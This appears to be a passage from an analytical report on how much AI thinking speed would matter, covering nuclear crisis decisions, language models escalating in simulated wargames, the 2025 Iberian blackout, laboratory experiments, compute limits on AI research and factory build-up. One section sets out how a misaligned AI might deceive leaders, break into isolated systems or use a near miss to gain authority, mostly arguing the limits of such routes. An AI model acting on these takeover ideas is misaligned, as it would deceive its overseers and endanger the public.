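Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the computers that searched satellite data for American missile launches. The word "Launch" appeared on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018), and the system went on to report five missiles.

Petrov later said that he took about five minutes to decide that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new warning system. Ground radar operators had also seen nothing. He then had to wait many more minutes to learn whether he was right. Investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

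Faster thinking would not have helped Petrov much. His reasoning was short, and the radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until any missiles had risen above their horizon. An AI thinking a thousand times faster would have had to wait for the same radars. It might have known more about how satellites fail, but that advantage would have come from knowledge, not from speed. Petrov also had no authority to launch. His task was to report, and the minutes he spent left his superiors less time to decide.

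### Flash war

The military analyst Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, sees the flash crash of 2010 as a warning about war. He argues that rival militaries automate some of their forces because the slower side loses engagements, and that they keep their software secret, so nobody can test how the two sets of programs will behave together. One side's program then treats a move by the other side as an attack and responds, the other side's program responds to that, and the exchange escalates before any leader knows it has begun. Scharre calls this a flash war. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but rival armies have no outside authority that could stop or undo their exchange.

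The programs can escalate a conflict without any of them malfunctioning. Strategists distinguish accidental escalation, which nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other to see the act as escalation. Speed makes inadvertent escalation more likely because neither side has time to explain what it meant. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists flash wars among the fears about military AI, along with planners relying on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect.

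Armed forces began delegating some decisions to machines long before modern AI. A warship's radar can't detect a missile skimming a few metres above the sea until it is less than 30 kilometres away. At the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 80 seconds, and at three times that speed in under 30 seconds. Since about 1980, warships have therefore carried guns that can find, track and fire at a missile without waiting for a human command.

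Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the danger when time is short. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both people aboard. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

The first exchange of a flash war would probably be small compared with a full war, because only automated forces already within reach of each other could fight, and they could fire only the ammunition they carried. Reinforcements would still move at the speed of ships and trucks. The greater danger is what leaders would do next, with people dead and no reliable account of who started it.

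In 2020, RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which reports on a wargame about a conventional conflict. The players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and they changed how much freedom the machines had to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding opponents' signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. The game illustrates how such an escalation might happen, but one exploratory game cannot show how often it would. Its machines were also hypothetical, defined by the game's rules years before today's language models.

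### Language models in simulated crises

More recent studies let language models make the decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

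In every game, at least one side resorted to nuclear signalling, which can be limited to alerts and posturing, and both sides did in 95% of games. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed a lesser choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

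GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained may therefore behave quite differently when it is about to run out of time. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the change. The models were also playing characters in a game with a winner, and might act differently as advisers in a real crisis.

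*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on much simpler tasks. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. This produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times. On the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

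The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models significantly more likely to choose a nuclear option. The largest increase was 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have been more consistent.

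Neither study varied how fast the models thought. Payne counted deadlines in turns, so a model that took an hour over each move would have played the same game as one that took a second. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no time limit. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and human business students the same four geopolitical simulations and menus of actions, so their choices can be compared. To measure what speed adds, researchers would have to simulate a crisis in real time, with messages arriving at fixed times, and have the same model play at several speeds.

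Payne's word counts suggest how much deliberation would fit into such a test. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers spoke about 260,000 recorded words in 43 hours of meetings. A model writing 65 tokens a second could produce that many words in an hour and a half. At 750 tokens a second it would need less than eight minutes, well within the flight time of a missile from Moscow. But the crisis lasted thirteen days, much of it spent waiting for the other side. One letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form, and even a faster adviser would have had to wait for it before answering. The two governments set up a direct line the following year.

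### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Some physical processes are too fast for people to manage even when nobody is attacking. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E 'Factual Report' on 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* quotes the official factual report, which calls this the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the expert panel's timeline.

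| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Power and voltage begin to swing across the grid, for a few minutes each time, and operators act to calm the swings |
| 12:32 | The first generators disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A rapid series of larger disconnections begins |
| 12:33:21 | The main lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese systems have collapsed |

The operators had warning signs for almost half an hour and used that time, but the collapse itself took about a minute and a half, and its last stage took 27 seconds. A person can press a button in one second but needs minutes to understand a fault that spans two countries and telephone a power station. A model writing 65 tokens a second could produce about 1,300 words of reasoning in those 27 seconds, but it could act on that reasoning only if the grid companies had already given it direct control of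 equipment that could help.

Automatic schemes responded in time to disconnect customers, which normally rescues a grid that has lost generators, but they could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed them for a shortage of power, whereas this collapse involved excessive voltage. Sandberg sees this weakness in automatic safeguards generally.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. In the half hour before the collapse, a fast and accurate model of the grid might have helped operators choose better measures. In the final seconds, the outcome depended almost entirely on equipment that engineers had installed and programmed long before.

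Recovery took far longer than the collapse. According to Digital Substation, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, where the recovery lasted roughly 640 times as long as the failure. Engineers had to restart power stations and reconnect the network piece by piece. A brief failure can therefore cause a long disruption, though in this case power was back by the next day.

### What speed would give a misaligned AI

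A misaligned AI could gain influence over frightened people who have no time to check what it tells them, even without access to any weapon. A RAND paper on AI and nuclear war pointed out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. If it gave the first coherent explanation of a confusing alarm, leaders might judge everything they heard afterwards against that explanation.

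Most of this influence would come from already being the adviser, not from speed. A person can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, and a model running at 65 tokens a second writes that many in 25 seconds. The person would not read any more if the model were a thousand times faster. The faster model could use the remaining time to choose its words better, but a system that planned ahead could also have prepared them weeks before.

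Using one model for several jobs could be more dangerous than using a fast one. If the same AI sorted the satellite data, summarised the intelligence and drafted the options, leaders might mistake three matching reports for independent confirmation. Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with independent radars. Warning systems that rely on different physical signals, with different software and staff, would give leaders a similar check today.

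Speed would matter more where people have delegated decisions to machines. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* reports that fully autonomous weapons are already in use, and that Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute warned that the room for human judgment is shrinking, including in the nuclear field, and said that AI is entering early-warning systems and intelligence collection, according to an October 2026 Associated Press report relayed by Lebanon24. An AI that controlled weapons with permission to fire could act before any officer understood its intentions. However, permission to fire one missile-defence gun would not give the AI control of an army, and people could still cut off the gun's fuel and ammunition.

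People still hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so an AI would have to deceive them or break into systems that their owners go to great lengths to isolate. Even if it succeeded in provoking a nuclear war, it would not necessarily gain power. To keep running, an AI needs electricity, spare parts, and people or robots to maintain its computers, and such a war would destroy much of that. This would not deter an AI whose aims did not require its own survival or anyone else's. But a war that nobody could direct would set back most plans for gaining lasting control.

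A near miss might serve such an AI better. After a false alarm, officials could conclude that people are too slow and give machines more authority, though they could also conclude the opposite, as admirers of Petrov do. Either change would require budgeting, procurement and training, which take years, and people could use that time to investigate what caused the alarm.

### What governments have promised

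Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, and the other two are Israel and North Korea. India restated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*.

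Agreement on anything more specific has been harder. OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly passed a Mexican-led resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution does not bind governments. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it, and that critics objected to vague wording that might restrict military development.

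The same Russian site, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the three largest nuclear powers were seeking an agreement on human control around their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration of 19 November repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). That report mentions no clause on AI, and neither does the summary in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), which lists UN reform, fuel supplies, immunity for officials and nuclear war. President Trump did say that he and President Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*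 (2026).

In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference, as Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons* reports.

The national pledges cover the decision to use a weapon, but not necessarily the warnings and analysis that lead up to it. A president who orders a launch after reading a machine-written summary for two minutes has arguably kept the pledge. Other governments would find it hard to check how much a leader relies on such summaries, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot show what software a command centre runs.

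## Can more thinking replace experiments?

A plan that needs a new material, medicine or machine can rarely do without experiments, and each experiment takes time to run. Kelly and Amodei disagree about how much of that time better thinking could save. In the formula K/s + W, the ceiling of 1 + K/W holds only while the waiting time W stays fixed, so the ceiling rises if a fast thinker can cut W by thinking more.

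### What a saved day is worth

Suppose a planner can avoid one day of waiting by doing x extra days of thinking, measured at human speed. An AI that thinks s times as fast as a person does that thinking in x/s days, so it saves time whenever x is less than s. A person saves time only when x is less than 1. For example, if a year of thinking would make a three-week test unnecessary, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do that thinking in less than four days, whereas a person would finish sooner by running the test.

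People already replace some experiments with thinking when tests are expensive. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* contrasts software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because a trial costs almost nothing. Engineers who build a space probe work for a long time to get it exactly right, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general equipment that they can direct from Earth if they think of a new experiment later. The example doesn't show how far thinking could replace experiments.

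Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to reduce W, either by needing fewer rounds of experiments or by making each round shorter.

| Method | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the answer from existing data | Teaching a robot to walk in a simulation | The data may not contain the answer |
| Find a faster test | Ageing a plastic in an oven instead of on a roof | The fast test may measure something else |
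| Run many rough tests at once | Trying thousands of mixtures in tiny wells | All the rough tests may share one error |
| Combine several tests | Pooling water samples | The results may be impossible to untangle |
| Build quicker apparatus | Better machines for reading DNA | Building it takes time too |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | A satellite clock with an optional correction | The number of cases can multiply |

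Heat can shorten tests of how materials age. As a rule of thumb, a chemical reaction doubles in speed for every 10 °C of warming, so a plastic kept 40 °C hotter ages 16 times faster, and a five-year test takes less than four months. This works only if heat speeds up the same damage that time would cause. Quick tests can also mislead in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and took the steadier heartbeat as an early sign that the patients were safer. When a trial counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

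Enough rough tests can match a careful one if their errors are random. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so a test with ten times the error needs about a hundred repeats to match the careful one. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share.

Clever planning saves the most time when tests can be combined. Suppose that one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated. A technician could test half of them together, then half of the suspect half, and so on, finding the bad sample in ten rounds. A better planner would number the samples in binary and mix ten pools at the start, one for each digit, with each pool containing every sample that has a 1 in that position. The pattern of positive and negative pools then gives the number of the bad sample after one round. But if two samples are contaminated, the pattern combines their numbers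 and may point to a clean one.

### What the genome project and relativity show

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, as an example of intelligent people working on whatever is slowing them down. Planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most of the mapping took place in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment. The progress did come in a late burst, but their dates seem slightly off, since the project announced a draft of most of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it declared the work complete.

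Much of the thinking went into better machines, which then read DNA faster. This supports the claim that planners can shorten a wait by building faster equipment. But taking 13 years instead of 15 is only 1.15 times faster, and the 15 years was an estimate. A fast AI might have designed the later machines at the start. How much time that would have saved depends on how much of the first decade was spent on ideas and how much on building and testing equipment.

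Yudkowsky and Soares's other case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which they say took eight years to test on new data. The test came in May 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent the starlight as the theory predicted. Einstein had completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse, but eight years is right if one counts from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction.

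They argue that careful thinkers did not need the 1919 eclipse to accept general relativity. The theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, and astronomers had known about the drift since 1859. This is good evidence that old data can contain an answer that nobody has extracted. But astronomers had collected those data over more than a century, and someone in 1700 would not have had them, however fast they thought.

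Einstein's 1911 prediction of how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight was only half the correct value. An expedition set out to test it at the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war prevented the observations. Einstein then found the right value by further thought, without eclipse data, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But in 1911 he did not know that he was wrong, and anyone who had relied on his first figure to build something would have learned of the error only when what they built failed.

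Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested general relativity in less than a day by checking the clocks on satellites. The first satellite flew in 1957, so in 1915 this test was still decades of engineering away. An AI today would have far more equipment, so it could find quick tests more easily, but only for questions that the existing equipment can answer.

Engineers can design a device to work with either answer to an open question. On a GPS test satellite in 1977, they included a correction for relativity that controllers could switch on from the ground. The clock ran for about three weeks without it and gained some 38 microseconds a day, very close to the prediction, so the controllers switched the correction on. This method works well for one yes-or-no question, but ten such questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Ten switches can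 cover them all if each question affects a separate part of the device. Otherwise, the builder may need a different design for each combination.

### The 2013 reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), an essay replying to Kelly, makes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky and Soares do. It argues that a superintelligence could choose better experiments and run them faster, in parallel, and with less material, until the "calendar time" that Kelly insists on hardly mattered. One of its examples is a robot that runs 1,536 chemical tests at once, with 23 billionths of a litre of each compound.

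Another example is replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond falling inside a tiny vacuum chamber. A fall from the tower, about 56 metres high, takes 3.4 seconds, while a one-millimetre fall takes 0.014 seconds, about 240 times less. Shrinking an experiment shortens many physical waits, but a living cell is already small, and a smaller dish won't make it divide sooner. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Kelly's objection applies to these networks too, because someone has to check them against real cells, and *Think Twice* acknowledges that models need physical tests.

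The essay also argues that good thinkers need surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon from a 6-by-7-pixel image containing about 168 bits of information. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only about ten bits. Someone who had never seen him could not have learned his face from 42 pixels. Similarly, a few measurements may be enough for scientists to choose among existing explanations, but not to come up with a new one.

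*Think Twice* supports its case with inventions that came late. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago but didn't see cells through them until the seventeenth century. Perhaps a genius could have built a microscope in antiquity. But such inventions look easier in hindsight, because we remember the neglected ideas that eventually worked and forget those that would have wasted a lifetime. *Think Twice* also guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster during the Second World War, and credits money, more scientists, harder work and closer collaboration. However, two of its examples, radar and the first jet aircraft, existed before the fighting began.

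The essay mainly suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It gives no evidence for that ratio, which is what Kelly and his critics disagree about.

### Chains, chaos and growth

Parallel tests can replace some rounds, but this takes many more tests. Suppose a device has a dial with a million settings, and it works at every setting up to some unknown point and fails beyond it. With m tests in each round, an engineer can divide the remaining range into m + 1 parts and keep the one that contains that point. After r rounds, the engineer can tell apart (m + 1)^r settings.

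| Tests per round | Rounds needed | Total wait at three weeks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 weeks |
| 9 | 6 | 18 weeks |
| 99 | 3 | 9 weeks |
| 999 | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 999,999 | 1 | 3 weeks |

Halving the number of rounds means roughly squaring the number of tests in each round, and the wait can't fall below one round however many tests are run. The planner's speed doesn't matter, because a person can work out the next settings in a minute. Knowledge can reduce the number of rounds. If theory narrows the million settings to a thousand, an engineer running one test per round needs ten rounds instead of twenty.

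Real research is often harder to run in parallel, because the result of one round determines the next question. Engineers can't test an engine made of a new alloy until the alloy exists. A drug developer who wants to know whether patients stay healthy for five years has to wait five years or rely on an early sign that may mislead.

Simulation can replace experiments when people already know the underlying rules well. Yudkowsky and Soares point to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. Engineers understand the mechanics of a robot's joints, and they can randomly vary friction and weight during training so that the robot can handle the values it meets in reality. Simulation is harder in biology, because for many processes in the body nobody has collected data comparable to the decades of protein structure measurements used to train AlphaFold.

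Detailed simulations can also be much slower than the thing they imitate. A program that follows every atom of a protein advances about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, and each step depends on the one before. The fastest purpose-built computers simulate about 100 microseconds of a small protein's motion in a day. At that rate, one second of motion would take 27 years. Better thinkers might find shortcuts, such as AlphaFold for predicting protein structure, but somebody would have to test each one.

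Amodei describes chaotic systems, in which small errors soon ruin a prediction. A planner can often avoid these systems by building things that behave predictably. For example, engineers can calculate the load on a bridge without knowing next month's weather.

Experiments also have to wait for cells to grow. Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten days. Common laboratory bacteria can divide every 20 minutes and reach the same increase in under three and a half hours, so a planner who can use bacteria saves more than a week. A planner who only needs a protein may not have to grow cells for each test, because the contents of broken-open cells keep making proteins for some hours.

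### A laboratory that ran on GPT-5's designs

This last method, cell-free protein synthesis, was used in one of the best-documented trials of AI-run experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks made them, measured the protein they produced and returned the results to the model. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the model and robots tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The lowest cost per gram of the test protein was $422, 40% below the $698 achieved in the best earlier work, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

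The robots saved decades of waiting by working in parallel. A mixture usually needed 20 hours to react, so 36,000 of them in sequence would have taken 82 years. But the last three rounds still took two months, or about 20 days each, and the 20-hour reaction accounts for only 4% of a round. Much of the rest presumably went on queues for the robots and on work by staff, who prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the robots' instructions, changed solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and bought chemicals that GPT-5 suggested.

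Faster thinking would have made little difference. Even if GPT-5 had spent a whole day thinking in each of the six rounds, instant answers would have saved only six days out of six months. If better organisation had cut each round to two days, the project would have finished in under two weeks. Some of the waiting in a laboratory is avoidable, so an AI that could reorganise the work might shorten it a great deal. It would still need staff or robots that followed its instructions, and would have to wait for chemicals to be delivered.

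It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record, and they also improved the DNA and the cell extract. Results then jumped, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes. Extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier mixture, and the standard recipe for the new reactions fixed both at lower amounts, so part of the saving apparently did not depend on the model's choices. But GPT-5 had proposed several ingredients crucial to the earlier record before it saw the paper describing that record, which is some evidence that a model can make useful guesses from published work.

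The trial also shows how a rough test can mislead. The robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, where the reaction gets less oxygen than in a tube. The mixture that was cheapest in tubes made 3.04 grams of protein per litre there, but only 0.29 in the smallest wells, where it had the lowest yield of the six finalists. Researchers caught this by retesting promising mixtures in larger containers, a slower step. One finalist was also tested on twelve other proteins and made only some of them in useful amounts.

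OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that in much of biology "the bottleneck is iteration". According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits not superior intelligence but experiments that ran around the clock and shared data across many parallel hypotheses. The trial advertises what both companies sell, but their explanation fits the numbers.

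### Novices with a chatbot

Few misaligned AIs would have access to an automated laboratory, so many plans would depend on what people can do with an AI's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such advice. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn a series of tasks without a teacher. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

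Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Their results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error.

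The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. That average counts people who never succeeded as taking the full period, so it reflects both a higher success rate (69% against 55%) and faster success. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in time for the core sequence or the other tasks. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

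The trial cannot show what faster thinking would add, because the participants worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week, and the models waited while they read, pipetted and came back the next day. A model a thousand times faster would have spent most of its time waiting for the next question. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an AI with a hidden aim would have to obtain. Newer models and experienced helpers might do much better, but the trial did not measure by how much. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that the novices often needed to see the hand movements.

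### AI research waits for chips

AI research is a mixed case. The experiments are digital, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they often involve training a model, which can occupy many chips for days. If AI systems do the research, their thinking also uses chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a company that runs 200,000 copies of a coding AI at 30 times human speed. Knowt's study notes, also titled *AI 2027*, put the resulting speedup in the company's overall progress at only fourfold because computing power is limited. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the scenario, gives the arithmetic behind such figures. It treats the copies as equivalent to 50,000 workers who each finish tasks 30 times faster than the best people. Coding then becomes perhaps 100 times faster, but running experiments,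 discussing the results and choosing what to try next do not speed up by that much.

They estimate the overall gain from what the company could do with almost unlimited coding.

| Effect of very fast coding | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| All the chips can go to the most important project at once | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Researchers find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Fewer experiments fail because of bugs or run too long | 1.2 to 2 times |
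| Each experiment tests more things | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| All the copies share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

These multiply to about 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5, close to the scenario's 4. Several rows apply methods from Yudkowsky and Soares's list to chips. The gain depends on how far extra coding can shrink the experiments, and the ranges are guesses, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say. They replaced the model with a revised one in December 2025.

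Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster but have no additional chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. They assume that researchers with a tenth of their chips would progress at 40% of the normal rate, and extend this to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives 6.6 times the normal rate of progress, which they round to 7.

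Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% from 60%, the median answer of six AI safety researchers in an informal poll, because the largest companies depend more on chips. With 60%, the speedup is 14 instead of 7, assuming every further tenfold cut slows progress by the same proportion. In this kind of estimate, the speedup also grows without limit as researchers get faster. With the 40% figure, researchers a thousand times faster would progress 64 times faster, whereas a fixed wait would stop the gains much earlier. Nobody has been able to observe which pattern holds at such speeds.

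Sceptics and supporters of the scenario agree that chips are scarce. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports the supporters' argument that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently and that better algorithms account for about half of AI's scaling since 2020. The sceptics reply that researchers need chips to find out which algorithms are better.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to speed up its own development for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or chips. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents arrived is about 9%. The effect is therefore not yet strong enough to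 keep progress accelerating, but it has been growing.

One of their models closely resembles the formula K/s + W. Suppose that training an AI model involves two processes whose computing needs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computing, AI can cut the total by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a rapid advance that stalls when the part AI can't improve uses most of the computing. They expect larger gains where checking results takes few resources, as in making a model run more efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

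They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing on the final training of its models and 90% on experiments. This makes a shortage of chips for experiments plausible, but it doesn't show whether better researchers could manage with fewer chips. Two of the economists had earlier tried to measure that directly, with inconclusive results.

Even a strong feedback effect can be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. The loop runs twice a year if the delay is six months and twelve times if it is one month. Faster thinking shortens only the part of the delay that people or AI spend on design and analysis. Training the new model and testing it before relying on it still take time.

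In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists write that they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data could narrow the range, but the companies that have it have not published how they divide their computing between AI systems that do research and the experiments those systems are waiting for.

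## How fast can factories, robots and supplies be built up?

Factories make the chips that AI research needs, and they would also make most of the robots, power equipment and weapons that a misaligned AI might want. A fast AI could design a factory much sooner than people can, but the construction work and the machines inside would not speed up to match. Most researchers who have estimated how long a fully automated industry would take to double its capacity put it at about a year initially, and some think it could later fall to weeks.

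### Why a faster controller doesn't make a faster machine

Suppose a robot arm moves a load one metre in one second, speeding up for the first half of the distance and braking for the second, and the load and moving parts together weigh five kilograms. The top speed is two metres a second, and the kinetic energy, ½mv², is 10 joules. If a controller that thinks 100 times faster made the arm complete the same movement in a hundredth of a second, the top speed would be 200 metres a second. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each movement would take 10,000 times as much, or 100,000 joules. With no pause between movements, there would also be 100 times as many per second, so the power would rise a millionfold, from 10 watts to 10 megawatts, which is more than most electric locomotives deliver. The force would rise 10,000-fold, to the weight of about 20 tonnes, and the arm would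 break long before the force got that high.

Power therefore grows with the cube of speed. Doubling the speed of this arm takes eight times the power, while adding a second arm doubles the output for only twice the power. The power a ship's engines need follows roughly the same rule because of water drag. An AI that wants much more output would usually do better to build more machines than to run the old ones faster.

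Large machines also respond more slowly than small ones, as Sandberg points out. If a crane takes two seconds to start swinging its load, a model running at 750 tokens a second could write 1,500 tokens before the load moved. Faster cameras take noisier pictures, because a camera that takes 100 times as many pictures a second collects a hundredth of the light in each.

### Building time and waiting in line

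New machines take time to make, and so do the factories that make them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, collects building times for factories similar to those that would make robots. Several of the other figures below come from an appendix to *The AI industrial explosion part 3* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist who studies AI risk at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

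| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Build a car or robot factory in China | 6 to 9 months at best, usually 10 to 12 |
| Build one in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Convert an existing US car factory | 6 to 10 months |
| Build an advanced chip factory (TSMC's first in Arizona) | about 3½ years to volume production |
| Make one batch of advanced chips | about 3 months |
| Make a large power transformer | about 3 months, after a wait of years |
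| Build the hull of a ship | about 12 months |
| Ship heavy equipment from Shanghai to Rotterdam through Suez | about 4 weeks at 16 knots |

Data centres can go up faster than chip factories. Elon Musk's company xAI says it set up a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory building and brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power at first. Connecting to the grid is often the slower part. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically applied for a connection about five years earlier.

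Some of these waits are queues rather than building times. If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 300 orders, a new customer waits three years for something that takes three months to make. Binder leaves queues out of his calculations because an economy that wanted more transformers could build more transformer factories. A misaligned AI that needed one transformer next month would have to join the queue, outbid someone ahead of it, or steal one. Even the highest bidder would wait about three months for a transformer made to order, unless someone finds a quicker way to make it.

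Money and advance notice don't remove the delay either. SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, expects the current shortage to last through 2030, even though AI companies are paying heavily for memory and the industry expects the demand. The shortage is limited evidence of how slowly factories are built, because it also depends on how fast demand grows. Memory makers also have reason to build cautiously, because they lost a lot of money in past gluts. An AI making chips for its own use wouldn't have that worry, but it would still need time to build the factories.

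### Sixteen thousand humanoids

Humanoid robots come closest to doing any manual job, but very few exist. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly yearly output has been doubling.

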